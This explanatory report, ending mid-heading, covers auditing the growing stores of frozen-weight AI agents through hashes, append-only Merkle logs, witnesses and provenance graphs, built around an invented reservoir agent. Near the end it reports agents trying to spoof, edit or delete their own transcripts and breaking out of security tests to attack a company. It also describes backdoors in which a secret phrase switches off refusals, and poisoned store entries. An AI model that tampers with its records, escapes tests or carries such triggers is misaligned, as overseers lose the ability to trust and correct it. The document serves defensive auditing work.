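# Governing and auditing the growing knowledge stores of AI agents with fixed goals

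## How an agent with frozen weights keeps learning through an external store

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions as well as words. It runs a search, edits a file or sends an order to a machine, then uses the result to choose its next action. Each choice depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses as multipliers in its calculations. Developers set the weights through training, in which they give the model text and tasks, measure its errors, and adjust the weights to reduce them. Freezing the weights means ending this process, so that nothing the model encounters in service changes them.

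Most models in use today have frozen weights. From the 4.6 generation of Anthropic's Claude models onwards, each model name refers to one version whose weights don't change, and Anthropic releases any change under a new name. Because the weights are fixed, anyone who holds the files can check that the weights now running are the approved ones by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of the data changes. But the model's knowledge stops at a date. *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 Google Research post, describes deployed models as largely static for this reason and proposes a "sleep" phase that would write new facts into the model itself.

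The other route leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the agent a store, which is an external, growing collection of text or data that it reads when it acts. One item in the store (a fact, a record of an episode, a rule, a summary) is an entry. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a very simple store offered to developers, a folder of up to 2,000 text files. Each working session starts without any context from earlier ones, but the agent's instructions include the folder's location, and the agent opens, writes, edits and deletes the files with the same tools it uses for any others. The owner can make the folder read-only, and several agents can share it.

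*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework paper, describes four places where an agent can keep what it has learned: the text currently in front of the model, the model's internal activations, an external store, and weights that keep changing after deployment. Saved activations are useful only to the model that produced them, and are hard to inspect or edit fact by fact. Changing weights are even harder to inspect or edit this way. The external store is the option a person can open and read, which is why auditing it looks feasible.

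### The cycle, in an invented example

Suppose a town puts an agent with frozen weights in charge of its reservoir. The agent can open and close two intakes, set the chlorine dose and send notices to residents. Its instructions give it a fixed goal, to keep the water safe. On the first day, its store holds a few dozen entries, including a map of the sensors, the legal limits for some contaminants and a dosing procedure. Ten years later, it holds many thousands of readings, several revisions of the limits and many summaries, most of which no human wrote.

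The agent learns by repeating a cycle that begins with writing to the store. After a storm, for example, it records that the water at intake B turned cloudy within two hours. Designers can choose how strictly to control this writing. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a system in which the agent writes only after an episode has ended and it has been told the outcome. It writes one rule per episode, in the form "when this, then that". Notes it tries to save mid-conversation never reach the store, as a precaution against confident mistakes.

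The next step is to organise the store. Thirty storm records are clumsy to search, so some process condenses them into a derived entry, meaning one made from other entries, such as "Intake B clouds after heavy rain; close it for six hours." Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a separate job the company offers for this step. The job takes an existing store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions and produces a new store that merges duplicates, adds new insights, and replaces stale or contradicted values with the latest ones. The old store is left unchanged, so a reviewer can compare the two and discard the new one. The latest value may still be out of date, though, if it is the last reading from a reservoir sensor that has failed.

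Then, when a storm is approaching, the agent searches the store, finds the derived entry and the current limits, and closes intake B. It does this without rereading the thirty records, and it may never read them again.

Updating replaces an entry that is out of date. When the health authority lowers a limit, for example, the agent or an engineer replaces the entry that states it. Deleting removes entries that should no longer count, such as a month of readings from the broken sensor. Neither operation automatically changes the summaries derived from the old limit or the bad readings, because those are separate entries.

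*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next, adds a validation gate to the cycle between writing and organising, and auditing and rollback (restoring an earlier state) at the end. Research covers the stages unevenly. By the survey's count, 269 of the works deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, compared with 88 for auditing, 66 for forgetting and 27 for rollback. These are estimates from the survey's own corpus, but its searches deliberately sought work on governance, so the search method is unlikely to explain the gap.

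### Why behaviour changes when the weights do not

The whole arrangement fits in one line. Write θ for the weights, x for the input (the situation and the request), M_t for the store as it stands at time t, and R for the retrieval step, which picks entries from the store to suit the input. Then the agent's action is a draw from

p_θ( action | x, R(x, M_t) )

or, in words: the frozen model sets the probability of each action, given the input and the entries that retrieval has put in front of it. Nothing in the line requires θ to change for the action to change. The same weights with the same input can produce one action in March and another in June, because M_t has moved in between.

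Suppose the limit for a solvent has dropped from 15 to 10 micrograms per litre, the store holds both the old and new entries, and today's reading is 12. The reservoir agent closes the intake with probability 0.05 when shown the old limit and 0.95 when shown the new one. If the search returns the old entry eight times in ten, the chance of closing is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. Deleting the old entry raises the chance to 0.95. Keeping both entries but retuning the search to return the new one nine times in ten raises it from 0.23 to 0.86. The weights are identical in all these cases, so an auditor who checked only the weights would miss both changes, and one who also checked every entry would still miss the change to the search.

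### A loop at work

In *Memento-Skills*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an agent on this plan and used nearly the same formula, a sum over the entries that retrieval might pick. Each entry is a skill, a folder that holds a description, prompts and executable code. The agent starts with five skills for elementary jobs such as searching the web. For each task, a trained router picks the most promising skill, or the agent creates one if none fits. The frozen model (Gemini-3.1-Flash) carries out the skill's steps, and a language-model judge grades the answer against the correct one.

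Most of the learning happens in the writing step. After a failure, a language model reads the full trace of the attempt and identifies the skill most responsible. Another step then rewrites that skill's files to guard against the same error. If a skill's success rate stays below a threshold over enough attempts, the system stops patching it and either redesigns it or writes a new one. Every rewritten skill must pass an automatic test before it goes into the library. If it fails, the system restores the old version.

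The agent was tested on two sets of hard questions. On GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as web research, the library grew from 5 skills to 41, and the agent answered 66.0% of 65 unseen questions correctly. On a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, the library grew to 235 skills, and the agent answered 38.7% of 342 unseen questions correctly. A comparison system with the same model, retrieval and feedback, lacking only the ability to rewrite skills and add new ones, scored 52.3% on GAIA and 17.9% on the Humanity's Last Exam sample. The difference therefore measures what curating the store adds, since θ stayed constant throughout.

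The size of the gains calls for some caution, because the GAIA difference comes to about nine questions. The authors also found that most of the skills the agent had refined in training were never used in the GAIA test, because no test question resembled the training questions that produced them. Learning also depended on a judge with the answer key. The reservoir agent has no answer key and may find out years later, or never, that a decision was wrong.

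Two details matter when auditing such a system. First, an entry can be a program, so when the rewriting step edits a skill, it can change the code the agent will run next time as well as the information it has about the world. Second, the router is a trained model with its own weights, which a hash of the language model's weights does not cover. When Zhou and colleagues replaced keyword search with their trained router, the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 0.50 to 0.80.

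Tablan and colleagues, whose company supplies the store they tested, report a similar effect in a setting closer to ordinary office work. Their agents handled simulated bank customers, with four attempts at each of 97 tasks, and could search some 700 policy documents from the start. When the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lessons, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without a store. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. Because the tasks were repeated, part of this gain came from looking up answers the agent had already received. It is more telling that agents also improved when they used each other's stores. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points over its own baseline with a store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, and Claude gained nearly 7 with Mistral's. One agent's lessons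 can thus be passed to another as a set of files, along with any errors they contain.

### Why anyone would freeze an agent

Developers usually freeze an agent's weights because retraining needs expensive infrastructure, can damage abilities the model already had (catastrophic forgetting), and requires a fresh round of evaluation and safety testing for each new version. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that once an experience has spread through the weights, it is very hard to trace, expire or remove, whereas an owner can revise a single entry in a store. However, an old entry in the store is effectively forgotten if it falls too low in the search rankings for the agent to retrieve it.

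Skipping repeat safety tests because the weights are frozen may not be safe. A store that multiplies an agent's success rate by 2.6 has changed the agent's behaviour substantially, and an organisation that repeats its safety tests only when the weights change would never test the new behaviour.

A more ambitious reason to freeze an agent is to make its goal outlast the people who chose it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make lock-in feasible. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in means that an agent's or institution's goals are very likely to stay the same for a very long time, in this case at least millions of years.

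Digital information need not decay. If three copies of a bit each have a 1% chance of damage, taking the majority value reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. Better codes achieve the same reliability with far less redundancy, and similar methods protect computation as well as storage. If the copies are spread across the planet, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. Human institutions lose their goals as leaders age, die and hand over to people with other views. An AI system that can be copied exactly avoids this problem, so an institution that runs on such systems could in principle keep to its founding purpose indefinitely.

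Forethought claims only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or good, and the claim assumes that someone first solves the problem of giving an AI system the intended goal. Forethought is confident in the part about preserving information but less sure that a system's goals would stay fixed while it works.

Finnveden describes an easy case in which an agent's goals are stored in a "values-file", separate from everything else. The agent could then learn and improve without changing its goals, and redundant copies of the file would be enough to preserve them. Present language models have no such file, because the same weights store a model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry and whatever goals it has. Freezing all the weights also preserves the goals, but it is cruder because it keeps everything else in the weights from changing too.

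Freezing an agent's weights also preserves the gaps in its knowledge. As the three authors stress, an agent cannot pursue a goal in a changing world without learning facts and adjusting its rules of thumb. Error correction protects data from damage, but it does not prevent changes that result from processing the data correctly. Chemists may identify a new contaminant twenty years after the town approved its reservoir agent. The weights will hold nothing about it, so the agent can learn of it only through the store. What it reads there may change what counts as "safe" in practice, even though the wording of the goal stays the same. Forethought mentions that the institution could avoid most of this by stopping technological and social change altogether. Otherwise, an agent with frozen weights will still change through what is added to its store.

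### What an auditor of the store has to find out

Ding and colleagues propose a standard called temporal accountability. A system that meets it keeps a dated record of the information it held and its reasons for each action, and lets its owner trace and repair anything later found to be contaminated. Along with each entry's content, they would record who authorised its use, where it may apply, where it came from, whether anyone may revise it, and which decisions it influenced. They find that most systems explicitly represent only the content.

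Suppose that people in the invented town fall ill, and that the reservoir agent had left intake B open for two days in March. The auditor hashes the weights and they match. The remaining questions all concern the store:

- Is this the store as it stood in March, or has someone altered, removed or backdated entries since?
- Where did each relevant entry come from, and which readings lie behind each summary?
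- Who or what decided that an entry could go in, and who could have kept it out?
- Which entries did the agent actually have in front of it when it left the intake open, and which did the search pass over?
- If an engineer had deleted the bad readings in February, did their content survive in a summary, and could the town have gone back to an earlier state of the store?
- With the same weights and a different store, would the agent have closed the intake?
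- Who was entitled to change the store, who was able to, and would anyone else have noticed?

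## What hashes and append-only logs can prove

The auditor of the reservoir agent checked the weights first because that check has a definite answer. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the method relies on it being infeasible to find a different file with the same hash. The town can therefore hash the model's files on the day it approves them, hash them again ten years later and compare the results.

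### Checking weights against a known value

An intruder who can swap the files may also be able to swap the recorded hashes, so the town, or the model's publisher, signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since. The software that loads the model checks the signature, hashes the files and does not start if anything differs.

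OpenSSF Model Signing is an industry specification for signing AI models in this way. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes two weaknesses in how such checks usually run. An ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash a 100 GB model, and someone could alter the model between the check and its use, since it must first move to the graphics processor that will run it. The paper proposes hashing the model on the graphics processor instead. It also notes that a model must be hashed and signed again after every round of fine-tuning. An agent with frozen weights avoids this repeated work.

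An auditor in another city has a harder problem, because a compromised computer could return the right hash while running the wrong model. Remote attestation deals with this by having the chip sign the report. As Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe it, the auditor sends a fresh random number (the nonce) and the chip returns

σ = Sign_sk( Hash(code), nonce )

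where sk is a secret key held inside the hardware. The signature shows that this code is running in a genuine protected environment, and the nonce stops anyone from replaying an old answer. To establish which model ran, the measured code must also hash the weights as it loads them and reject any that differ from the approved ones. The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He also leave out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

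These proofs cover only the bytes that somebody chose to hash, so an attacker can alter other bytes undetected. Some new language models contain a large table of learned values, which they look up while processing text, and a small set of "fusion" weights that control how those values enter the calculation. The table is part of the model, separate from an agent's store. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the fusion weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, changing 0.019% of its parameters. The altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark when the prompt contained a secret phrase, against 0.9% without it. Hashes of the table and of the model's main weights would still match.

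Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, altered the computation graph, the part of a model file that lists the operations to perform and their order, without changing the weights. Here too, a secret phrase switched off the model's refusals. The two altered models complied with 62% and 70% of harmful test prompts, while the originals complied with none. An auditor who hashed only the weights would not detect the change.

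The remedy in both cases is to hash more. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing and signing the whole graph. Fogel and colleagues wrote a checker that compares a release with a signed list of all its files and rejects the release if any file is missing, extra or changed. It accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one. For an agent like the one in *Memento-Skills*, the list would also have to include the trained router.

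Even a complete list does not guarantee that a model is safe, as Fogel and colleagues acknowledge. The publisher may have signed a model that was already malicious, an attacker may have taken over the signing process, or someone may alter the model in memory after the check.

### Why a store has no correct value to compare

The weights θ pass the check if H(θ) = h*, where H is the hash function and h* is a value that the approver fixed in advance. Nobody can fix a hash in advance for tomorrow's store, because it will contain readings that no sensor has taken yet. A check against the first day's hash would fail once the first storm record was added and keep failing for the next ten years.

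The town could have an official sign a fresh hash of the store every night. The signature would show that the store in use is the one the official signed, but comparing two nights' hashes would not show how the store had changed, because changing a comma alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing every entry. An official who signs each night without rereading thousands of entries approves whatever the agent, or an intruder, has left there.

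The auditor therefore needs to check whether each change was permitted and whether it left the record of earlier changes intact. Permission depends on rules about who may write what, which a hash cannot supply. Cryptography can prove whether the earlier record is intact, provided that the town keeps an append-only log of changes to the store. When the agent replaces or deletes an entry in the store, the change is added as a new line at the end of the log, and the earlier lines stay as they were.

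### Building one hash for the whole log

The web already has logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that the site belongs to the bank. The certification authorities that issue certificates have sometimes issued them to the wrong party. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify how these logs work in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, and say that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

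Their worked example has seven log entries, which could be the first seven changes to the reservoir agent's store:

| Log entry | Change to the store | Leaf hash |
|---|---|---|
| d0 | Add the map of the sensors | a |
| d1 | Add the solvent limit, 15 micrograms per litre | b |
| d2 | Add the dosing procedure | c |
| d3 | Add a storm record: intake B turned cloudy within two hours | d |
| d4 | Add a summary: close intake B for six hours after heavy rain | e |
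| d5 | Replace the solvent limit with 10 micrograms per litre | f |
| d6 | Delete the storm record, which the summary now covers | j |

A letter with a number is a log entry, and a letter alone is a hash. The log software first hashes each entry to get a leaf hash, then hashes the results in pairs to get node hashes:

leaf(x) = HASH( 0x00 || x )

node(left, right) = HASH( 0x01 || left || right )

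The sign || means "followed by", and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that mark the two kinds of hash. Without those marks, a cheat could glue two leaf hashes together, present the result as if it were a log entry, and get the same final value. The seven leaf hashes then combine in three rounds:

g = node(a, b), h = node(c, d), i = node(e, f)

k = node(g, h), l = node(i, j)

root = node(k, l)

This structure is a Merkle tree. Seven entries do not divide evenly, so the left branch takes the largest power of two below the total, here four, and the right branch takes the other three. The same rule then divides each branch. Everyone who starts from the same list therefore builds the same tree and gets the same root hash. The operator commits to all seven entries and their order by signing and publishing that 32-byte hash.

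### Proving that an entry is there and that the past is intact

Suppose the town wants to show the auditor that its log contains the storm record, d3. It hands over the record and three hashes, [c, g, l], known as an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the record to get d and then works upwards:

h = node(c, d), k = node(g, h), root = node(k, l)

If the result equals the published root, the record is in the log. To pass off an altered record, the town would have to find different data that lead to the same hash. The auditor does not need to read the other six entries, and the proof works even though d6 has since removed the record from the store.

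The proof that nobody has rewritten the past, a consistency proof, compares two roots. Say the log had three entries on 31 January and seven on 31 March, and the health authority kept January's root, which was node(g, c). In March it asks the town to show that the new log extends the old one. In the notation of Laurie and colleagues, the answer is

PROOF(3, D[7]) = [c, d, g, l]

where 3 is the old size and D[7] is the list of seven entries. The authority makes two calculations with these four hashes. It checks that node(g, c) equals the root it kept from January. It then computes h = node(c, d), k = node(g, h) and node(k, l), and checks that the last value equals March's root.

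The hashes g and c appear in both calculations and together cover exactly the three old entries. The other two, d and l, cover everything the town has added since. Suppose the operator edits d1 to pretend that the solvent limit was always 10. That changes b, and therefore g. The March calculation then fails if the operator sends the authority the old g, and the January calculation fails if it sends the new one.

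Some consistency proofs are shorter. If the authority had kept the root for four entries, that root would be k, and the proof would be the single hash l. A proof for a log of n entries never needs more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. An agent that logged one change every second would need almost 32 years to write a billion entries. For a log of that size, log₂ n is about 29.9, so the authority could check two roots against each other with at most 30 + 1 = 31 hashes, or 992 bytes at 32 bytes each.

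The tree comes from work on computer logs. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) compared a "history tree", essentially the one Laurie and colleagues use, with the older hash chain, in which each hash covers one new event and the hash before it. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need 800 MB of data, while the history tree needed 3 KB. Their prototype logged 1,750 events per second on a single processor core and spent most of its time on signatures.

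They also explain why efficient proofs matter. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can roll the log back to an earlier point, write a different history from there and publish new roots. So every root must have some chance of being audited, and at least one auditor must be honest. Whoever adds an entry must also send the resulting root to the auditors at once, before anyone can persuade them to drop it.

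The same checks expose backdating, because an entry's position in the log is fixed when it is added, whatever date its writer gives it. If someone writes an entry in March and dates it 10 January, it will still be fourth or later in the log, while January's root covers only three entries.

These guarantees hold only while the hash function remains secure, which is a concern for an agent that its owners expect to run unchanged for decades. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) uses the longer SHA-512 in its examples as a cautious choice for long-lived records. The town could also rehash the whole log with a newer function and publish the new root while the old function is still secure.

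### From the log of changes to the current store

An inclusion proof for d1 shows that a solvent limit of 15 went into the store. But the agent needs the current limit, and the proof does not show that it is still 15. A careless or dishonest operator could present the proof without mentioning d5.

*Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) solves this by pairing the log with a map, which lists each key ("solvent limit") with its current value ("10"). The map is a Merkle tree with its own root and a slot for every possible 256-bit hash of a key. A computer can still calculate the root because nearly all the slots are empty. An empty slot also allows a short proof that a key is absent, so the town can show that the storm record is no longer in the store. The operator publishes each map root together with the size and root of the log behind it.

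An auditor needs both structures, because a log alone offers no practical way to prove that an entry is absent or that a value is current, and nobody can prove from a map alone that its history is intact. Together they allow short proofs of all three, but no short proof shows that the operator built the map correctly from the log. To check that, someone has to download every change and replay them in order, which Eijdenberg and colleagues expect a few dedicated auditors to do.

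The auditor can use the same replay to answer the first question about March. They start from an empty store and apply every change up to the last root before the intake stayed open, which reproduces the store as it was at that moment. The log has to hold the exact text of each change, because if a line held only the instruction "summarise the storm records", a language model might write a different summary on the second run. Keeping all of that text permanently conflicts with any duty to erase some of it.

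### When different people see different logs

Both kinds of proof compare a log with itself, so an operator can defeat them by keeping two logs and showing them to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose both logs begin with the same three entries. The fourth entry is the storm record in the log shown to the health authority, and a note that intake B stayed clear in the log shown to the town's insurer. The authority and the insurer each ask for consistency proofs over the following months and receive valid ones. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can get around their audits in this way, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

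A split view is easy to expose once the two parties compare the signed roots they have received. An honest log has only one root for each size, so two signed roots with different values for the same number of entries prove that the operator has misbehaved. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, proposed that browsers pass the roots they have seen to the websites they visit, which pass them to other browsers. A browser needs to keep only the root that covers the most entries, once it has checked that this version of the log extends the smaller ones. But the method works only if someone sees roots from both versions, and the reservoir's log might have only a handful of readers.

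Witnesses make the comparison routine. Each is an independent party that keeps the last root it accepted from a log. When the operator publishes a new root, it sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness adds its signature only if the proof is valid. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, users check for a quorum of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof. A witness that has signed the version with the storm record will not sign the other, because no valid proof connects them.

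The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses an operator would have to corrupt to get a full set of signatures on both versions. If a root needs signatures from N of M witnesses, any two quorums share at least 2N − M members, and every shared member would have to sign both versions. The operator needs only one dishonest witness if the quorum is three of five, but three if it is four of five.

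That calculation assumes everyone draws on the same five witnesses. According to a post to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops such logs, if the user of a log and the person monitoring it trust entirely separate witnesses, the operator can show each of them a different tree without anyone noticing. For the reservoir, this means the health authority, the residents and the insurer have to agree on a list of witnesses in advance, and it would be sensible to include some that the town does not pay.

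Witnesses can confirm that everyone sees the same log, but they do not read its entries. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices, where specialised monitors check whether the firmware is legitimate. This division lets the same witnesses serve almost any log, which keeps costs down. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), an independent proposal for an internet specification, would apply witness signatures to logs of an AI agent's identity, history and memory.

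### Two recorders built for agents

Two systems published in 2026 show the overhead of such logs when the entries come from an AI agent. Both record the agent's actions, which would include writing to a store.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) starts from cases where an agent has done damage and the organisations involved do not trust one another's records. The recorder writes one structured record for each action, showing what the model proposed, which automatic rules and which person approved it, what ran and what changed. Each record also includes hashes of the documents the agent retrieved and the code it was using, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task. The record omits the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between model versions and partly because providers may forbid logging it.

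Each record includes the hash of the one before. After every 100 records, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root M_t and links it to the previous batch:

R_t = H( M_t || R_{t−1} )

The recorder posts R_t to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and anyone can read. This replaces the witnesses, because everyone who looks up the batch finds the same 32 bytes. The operator keeps the records and can encrypt them, then give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

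In the tests, recording an action took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The designers measured the computation that the blockchain charges for and used it to project fees of $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain. A reservoir agent that acts once a second would produce about 16 GB of records a year and incur annual fees of about $720 on the secondary network or $2.2 million on the main chain. At any moment, up to 100 seconds of its actions would not yet be covered by a root, and an intruder could still rewrite them. Batches of ten would reduce that delay to ten seconds but raise the fees tenfold.

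The designers then tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. Plain logging detected none of the changes. Linking the records exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last record, which has no later record linked to it. Adding the trees exposed the changes to the last record as well. Only the version with blockchain roots detected a forked history. Since the mathematics already guarantees most of these results, the perfect scores show that the software works as designed but are little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined attacker. Most of the actions were synthetic, and only 38 came from real coding sessions, of which there were five. The designers did not compare the blockchain with a witnessed log, but they suggest that such a log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties can agree on an auditor beforehand, as a town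 and its health authority presumably can.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) concerns agents running on a person's own computer, where no company keeps a log for the user. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their hardware, and built a program called PunkGo to provide one. Its central component, the kernel, is the only part that can write to the log, and it treats the agents as untrusted. For each action, the kernel checks that the agent has permission, reserves part of the agent's budget, adds the action to a Merkle tree of the kind Laurie and colleagues specify, and returns a receipt. The owner can also require human approval for certain actions.

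Zhang states five properties that the system should always have:

- Nobody can change or delete earlier log entries.
- Every permitted action within budget goes into the log.
- The root always matches the log.
- Agents cannot act outside their permissions.
- No agent can overspend its budget.

The arguments for them are sketches that have not been machine-checked, and the kernel passed a small test of each. In one test, Zhang bypassed the kernel and edited the third of five events directly in the database, and that event's inclusion proof then failed.

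PunkGo's median time per action was at most 1.3 milliseconds, and it handled about 400 actions a second. An inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries was 14 hashes long, or 448 bytes, but took 19 milliseconds to produce because the software loads every hash in the log to find the 14 it needs. Zhang tried a log of 100,000 entries and found the test impractical. Merkle trees could in theory support logs ten thousand times as long, so the slowness is a defect in the current software, but it would affect a store that has grown for ten years.

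Zhang's "completeness" is narrower than the word suggests. Agents carry out actions themselves and then report them to the kernel, which records the reports without checking whether they are true. The kernel also does not log the actions it refuses. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions, five of them outside its permissions, and the log showed 15. For a knowledge store, the refused attempts may be the most interesting, since a run of them could be an early sign that someone is trying to poison it. Zhang replies that every attempt uses up part of the agent's budget, which limits probing. But in the sequence of steps the paper describes, the permission check comes before the kernel reserves anything, so it is hard to see how a refused attempt would use any budget. Zhang does offer logging refusals as an option.

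PunkGo also has no defence against the owner of the machine. Anyone with full control of the computer can stop the kernel, edit the database and build a new tree with a new, consistent root. Only a copy of the old root stored elsewhere would expose the change. PunkGo can export signed roots, but nothing outside it yet collects and compares them. That may be tolerable on a personal computer, but it is a problem when a town operates both the agent and the log, because the auditor has reason to doubt the town's records.

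### What a perfect log leaves open

If the reservoir's log works flawlessly, with honest witnesses and roots published every minute, the auditor can be sure that nobody has changed the record, but still has to check what went into it.

Some events may never reach the log. If an engineer opens the intake by hand, or the agent finds a route to the valves that bypasses the recorder, the log contains nothing to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness. Their chain of batches reveals a missing batch, but not an action that someone suppressed before it entered a batch. They suggest running the gateway through which the agent acts inside attested hardware, so that an auditor could confirm the approved recording software was in place. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, though a flaw in the hardware could still let an action go unrecorded. The auditor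 can also compare the log with an outside record, such as the valves' own counters.

A compromised recorder is worse, because it can produce a log that looks complete. Brömme points out that such a recorder could suppress a real message and record a harmless substitute with a valid hash, root and time. Brömme also cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, that documented attempts by agents to spoof, edit or delete the transcripts of what they had done. The investigation concerned a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of internal security tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roots published before a break-in still protect everything they cover, so frequent publication limits how much history an intruder can rewrite, but the log cannot prove that what the recorder writes afterwards is genuine.

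A log can also mislead when every entry is genuine. The operator might record clear-water readings every hour and cloudy ones once a day, or give the auditor valid inclusion proofs for the thirty entries that favour the town and omit the rest. An auditor with the right to read and replay the whole log can find the omitted entries, but not the cloudy readings that were never logged. The storm summary may also have been in the store throughout March without the agent's search ever returning it. A root hash can help prove what was in the store, but showing what the search should have returned takes a different kind of proof.

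Finally, an entry can be false from the start. Crosby and Wallach assume that a malicious client can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can secretly hide or alter an event once it is properly in the log. If the sensor at intake B failed in February and kept reporting clear water, the log holds a month of wrong readings in order, each with a valid proof. The auditor can show when each reading arrived and that nobody has changed it since, but has to trace the readings back to the sensor to find out that they are wrong.

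## Tracing each entry to its source

To trace an entry back to a sensor, an auditor needs its provenance, a record of where the entry came from and what people or programs did to it. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes such records for ordinary computing jobs as capturing what happened, when, where and how it happened, and who did it. If a store rewrites its own entries, the auditor also needs a record of which earlier entries went into each new one.

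### What a provenance record holds

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general vocabulary for describing provenance. In PROV, an entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible. For the reservoir, a storm summary is an entity, the summarising job is an activity and the AI system is the agent. The relation "wasGeneratedBy" links the summary to the job, and "wasDerivedFrom" links it to each reading behind it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agents' runs, notes that PROV has no terms specific to AI. Builders of agents therefore add their own.

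Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, propose a detailed record for each entry in an agent's store. It holds:

- the content, an identifier and the time of writing
- the writer, which may be the user, the agent, a tool or an outside party
- a hash of the original data, and another of the text the model had in front of it when it wrote the entry
- a trust level
- the parents, meaning the entries that this one draws on, with a weight for each
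- the writer's signature over all of the above

A flat log of writes doesn't record an entry's parents, the earlier entries it was derived from. It shows that the agent added a storm summary on a certain day, when certain readings were already in the store, but not which of the thousands of stored entries the summary was based on. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs the missing links from chronological logs by looking for evidence that one step depended on another. There is no benchmark with known answers yet for measuring how often such reconstructions are right. Merging makes tracing harder, because one entry may then replace a dozen from different sources.

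Who writes the record also matters. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant, uses software outside the agent to write it. When a tool specifies the file it is reading or editing, the software labels the link "observed". When a command runs a whole script, the software can't see which files the script uses, so it can only compare the working folder before and after the run.

Someone who can rewrite a store can also rewrite the provenance in it. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an untrusted snapshot contains both the disputed entries and the fields that certify them. An append-only log with outside witnesses solves this problem. For cases where no log survives, *MEMMARK* proposes hiding a mark in the store itself. Whenever several wordings or links would serve equally well, a secret key determines which is used, and the key's owner can later check for the pattern.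 Zhang, Mao and colleagues recovered a full 40-bit mark from a final snapshot. The mark can identify the system that wrote the store, but not where that system got its facts.

### One summary and its four readings

Suppose the town wants to know how long the water at intake B stays cloudy after heavy rain, and four figures are added to the store over one winter. Three come from the sensor at the intake, and the fourth comes from a forged report on a contractor's website. The agent summarises all four and acts on the summary in March.

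| Node | Content | Origin | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Cloudy for 6 hours | Sensor | None |
| r2 | Cloudy for 7 hours | Sensor | None |
| r3 | Cloudy for 5 hours | Sensor | None |
| r4 | Cloudy for 2 hours (forged) | Contractor's website | None |
| s | "Stays cloudy for about 5 hours" | Agent | r1, r2, r3, r4 |
| a | Reopen intake B after 5 hours | Agent | s |

This is a derivation graph, with an arrow from each of the four readings to the summary and another from the summary to the action. The arrows can never form a loop, because an entry draws only on entries that existed before it.

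The auditor follows the arrows backwards from the March action to the summary and then to the four readings, and sees that one of them, r4, did not come from the sensor. The auditor can also follow the arrows forwards from r4 to find everything it may have affected. Once someone shows that r4 is forged, the auditor knows which summary to review and can recalculate it. The four readings average five hours and the three genuine ones average six, so the agent reopened the intake about an hour too early.

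But nothing in the graph marks r4 as forged. Its record correctly shows that the agent copied the figure from that website on that day, and exposing the forgery takes outside evidence, such as the contractor's own files. The graph also doesn't show how the model arrived at "about 5 hours". It may have averaged the four figures, or ignored r4 and used the lowest sensor reading. If the summarising job had listed only r1, r2 and r3 as parents, a search forwards from r4 would find nothing, and the summary would appear to rest entirely on the sensor.

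### The Provenance Visibility requirement

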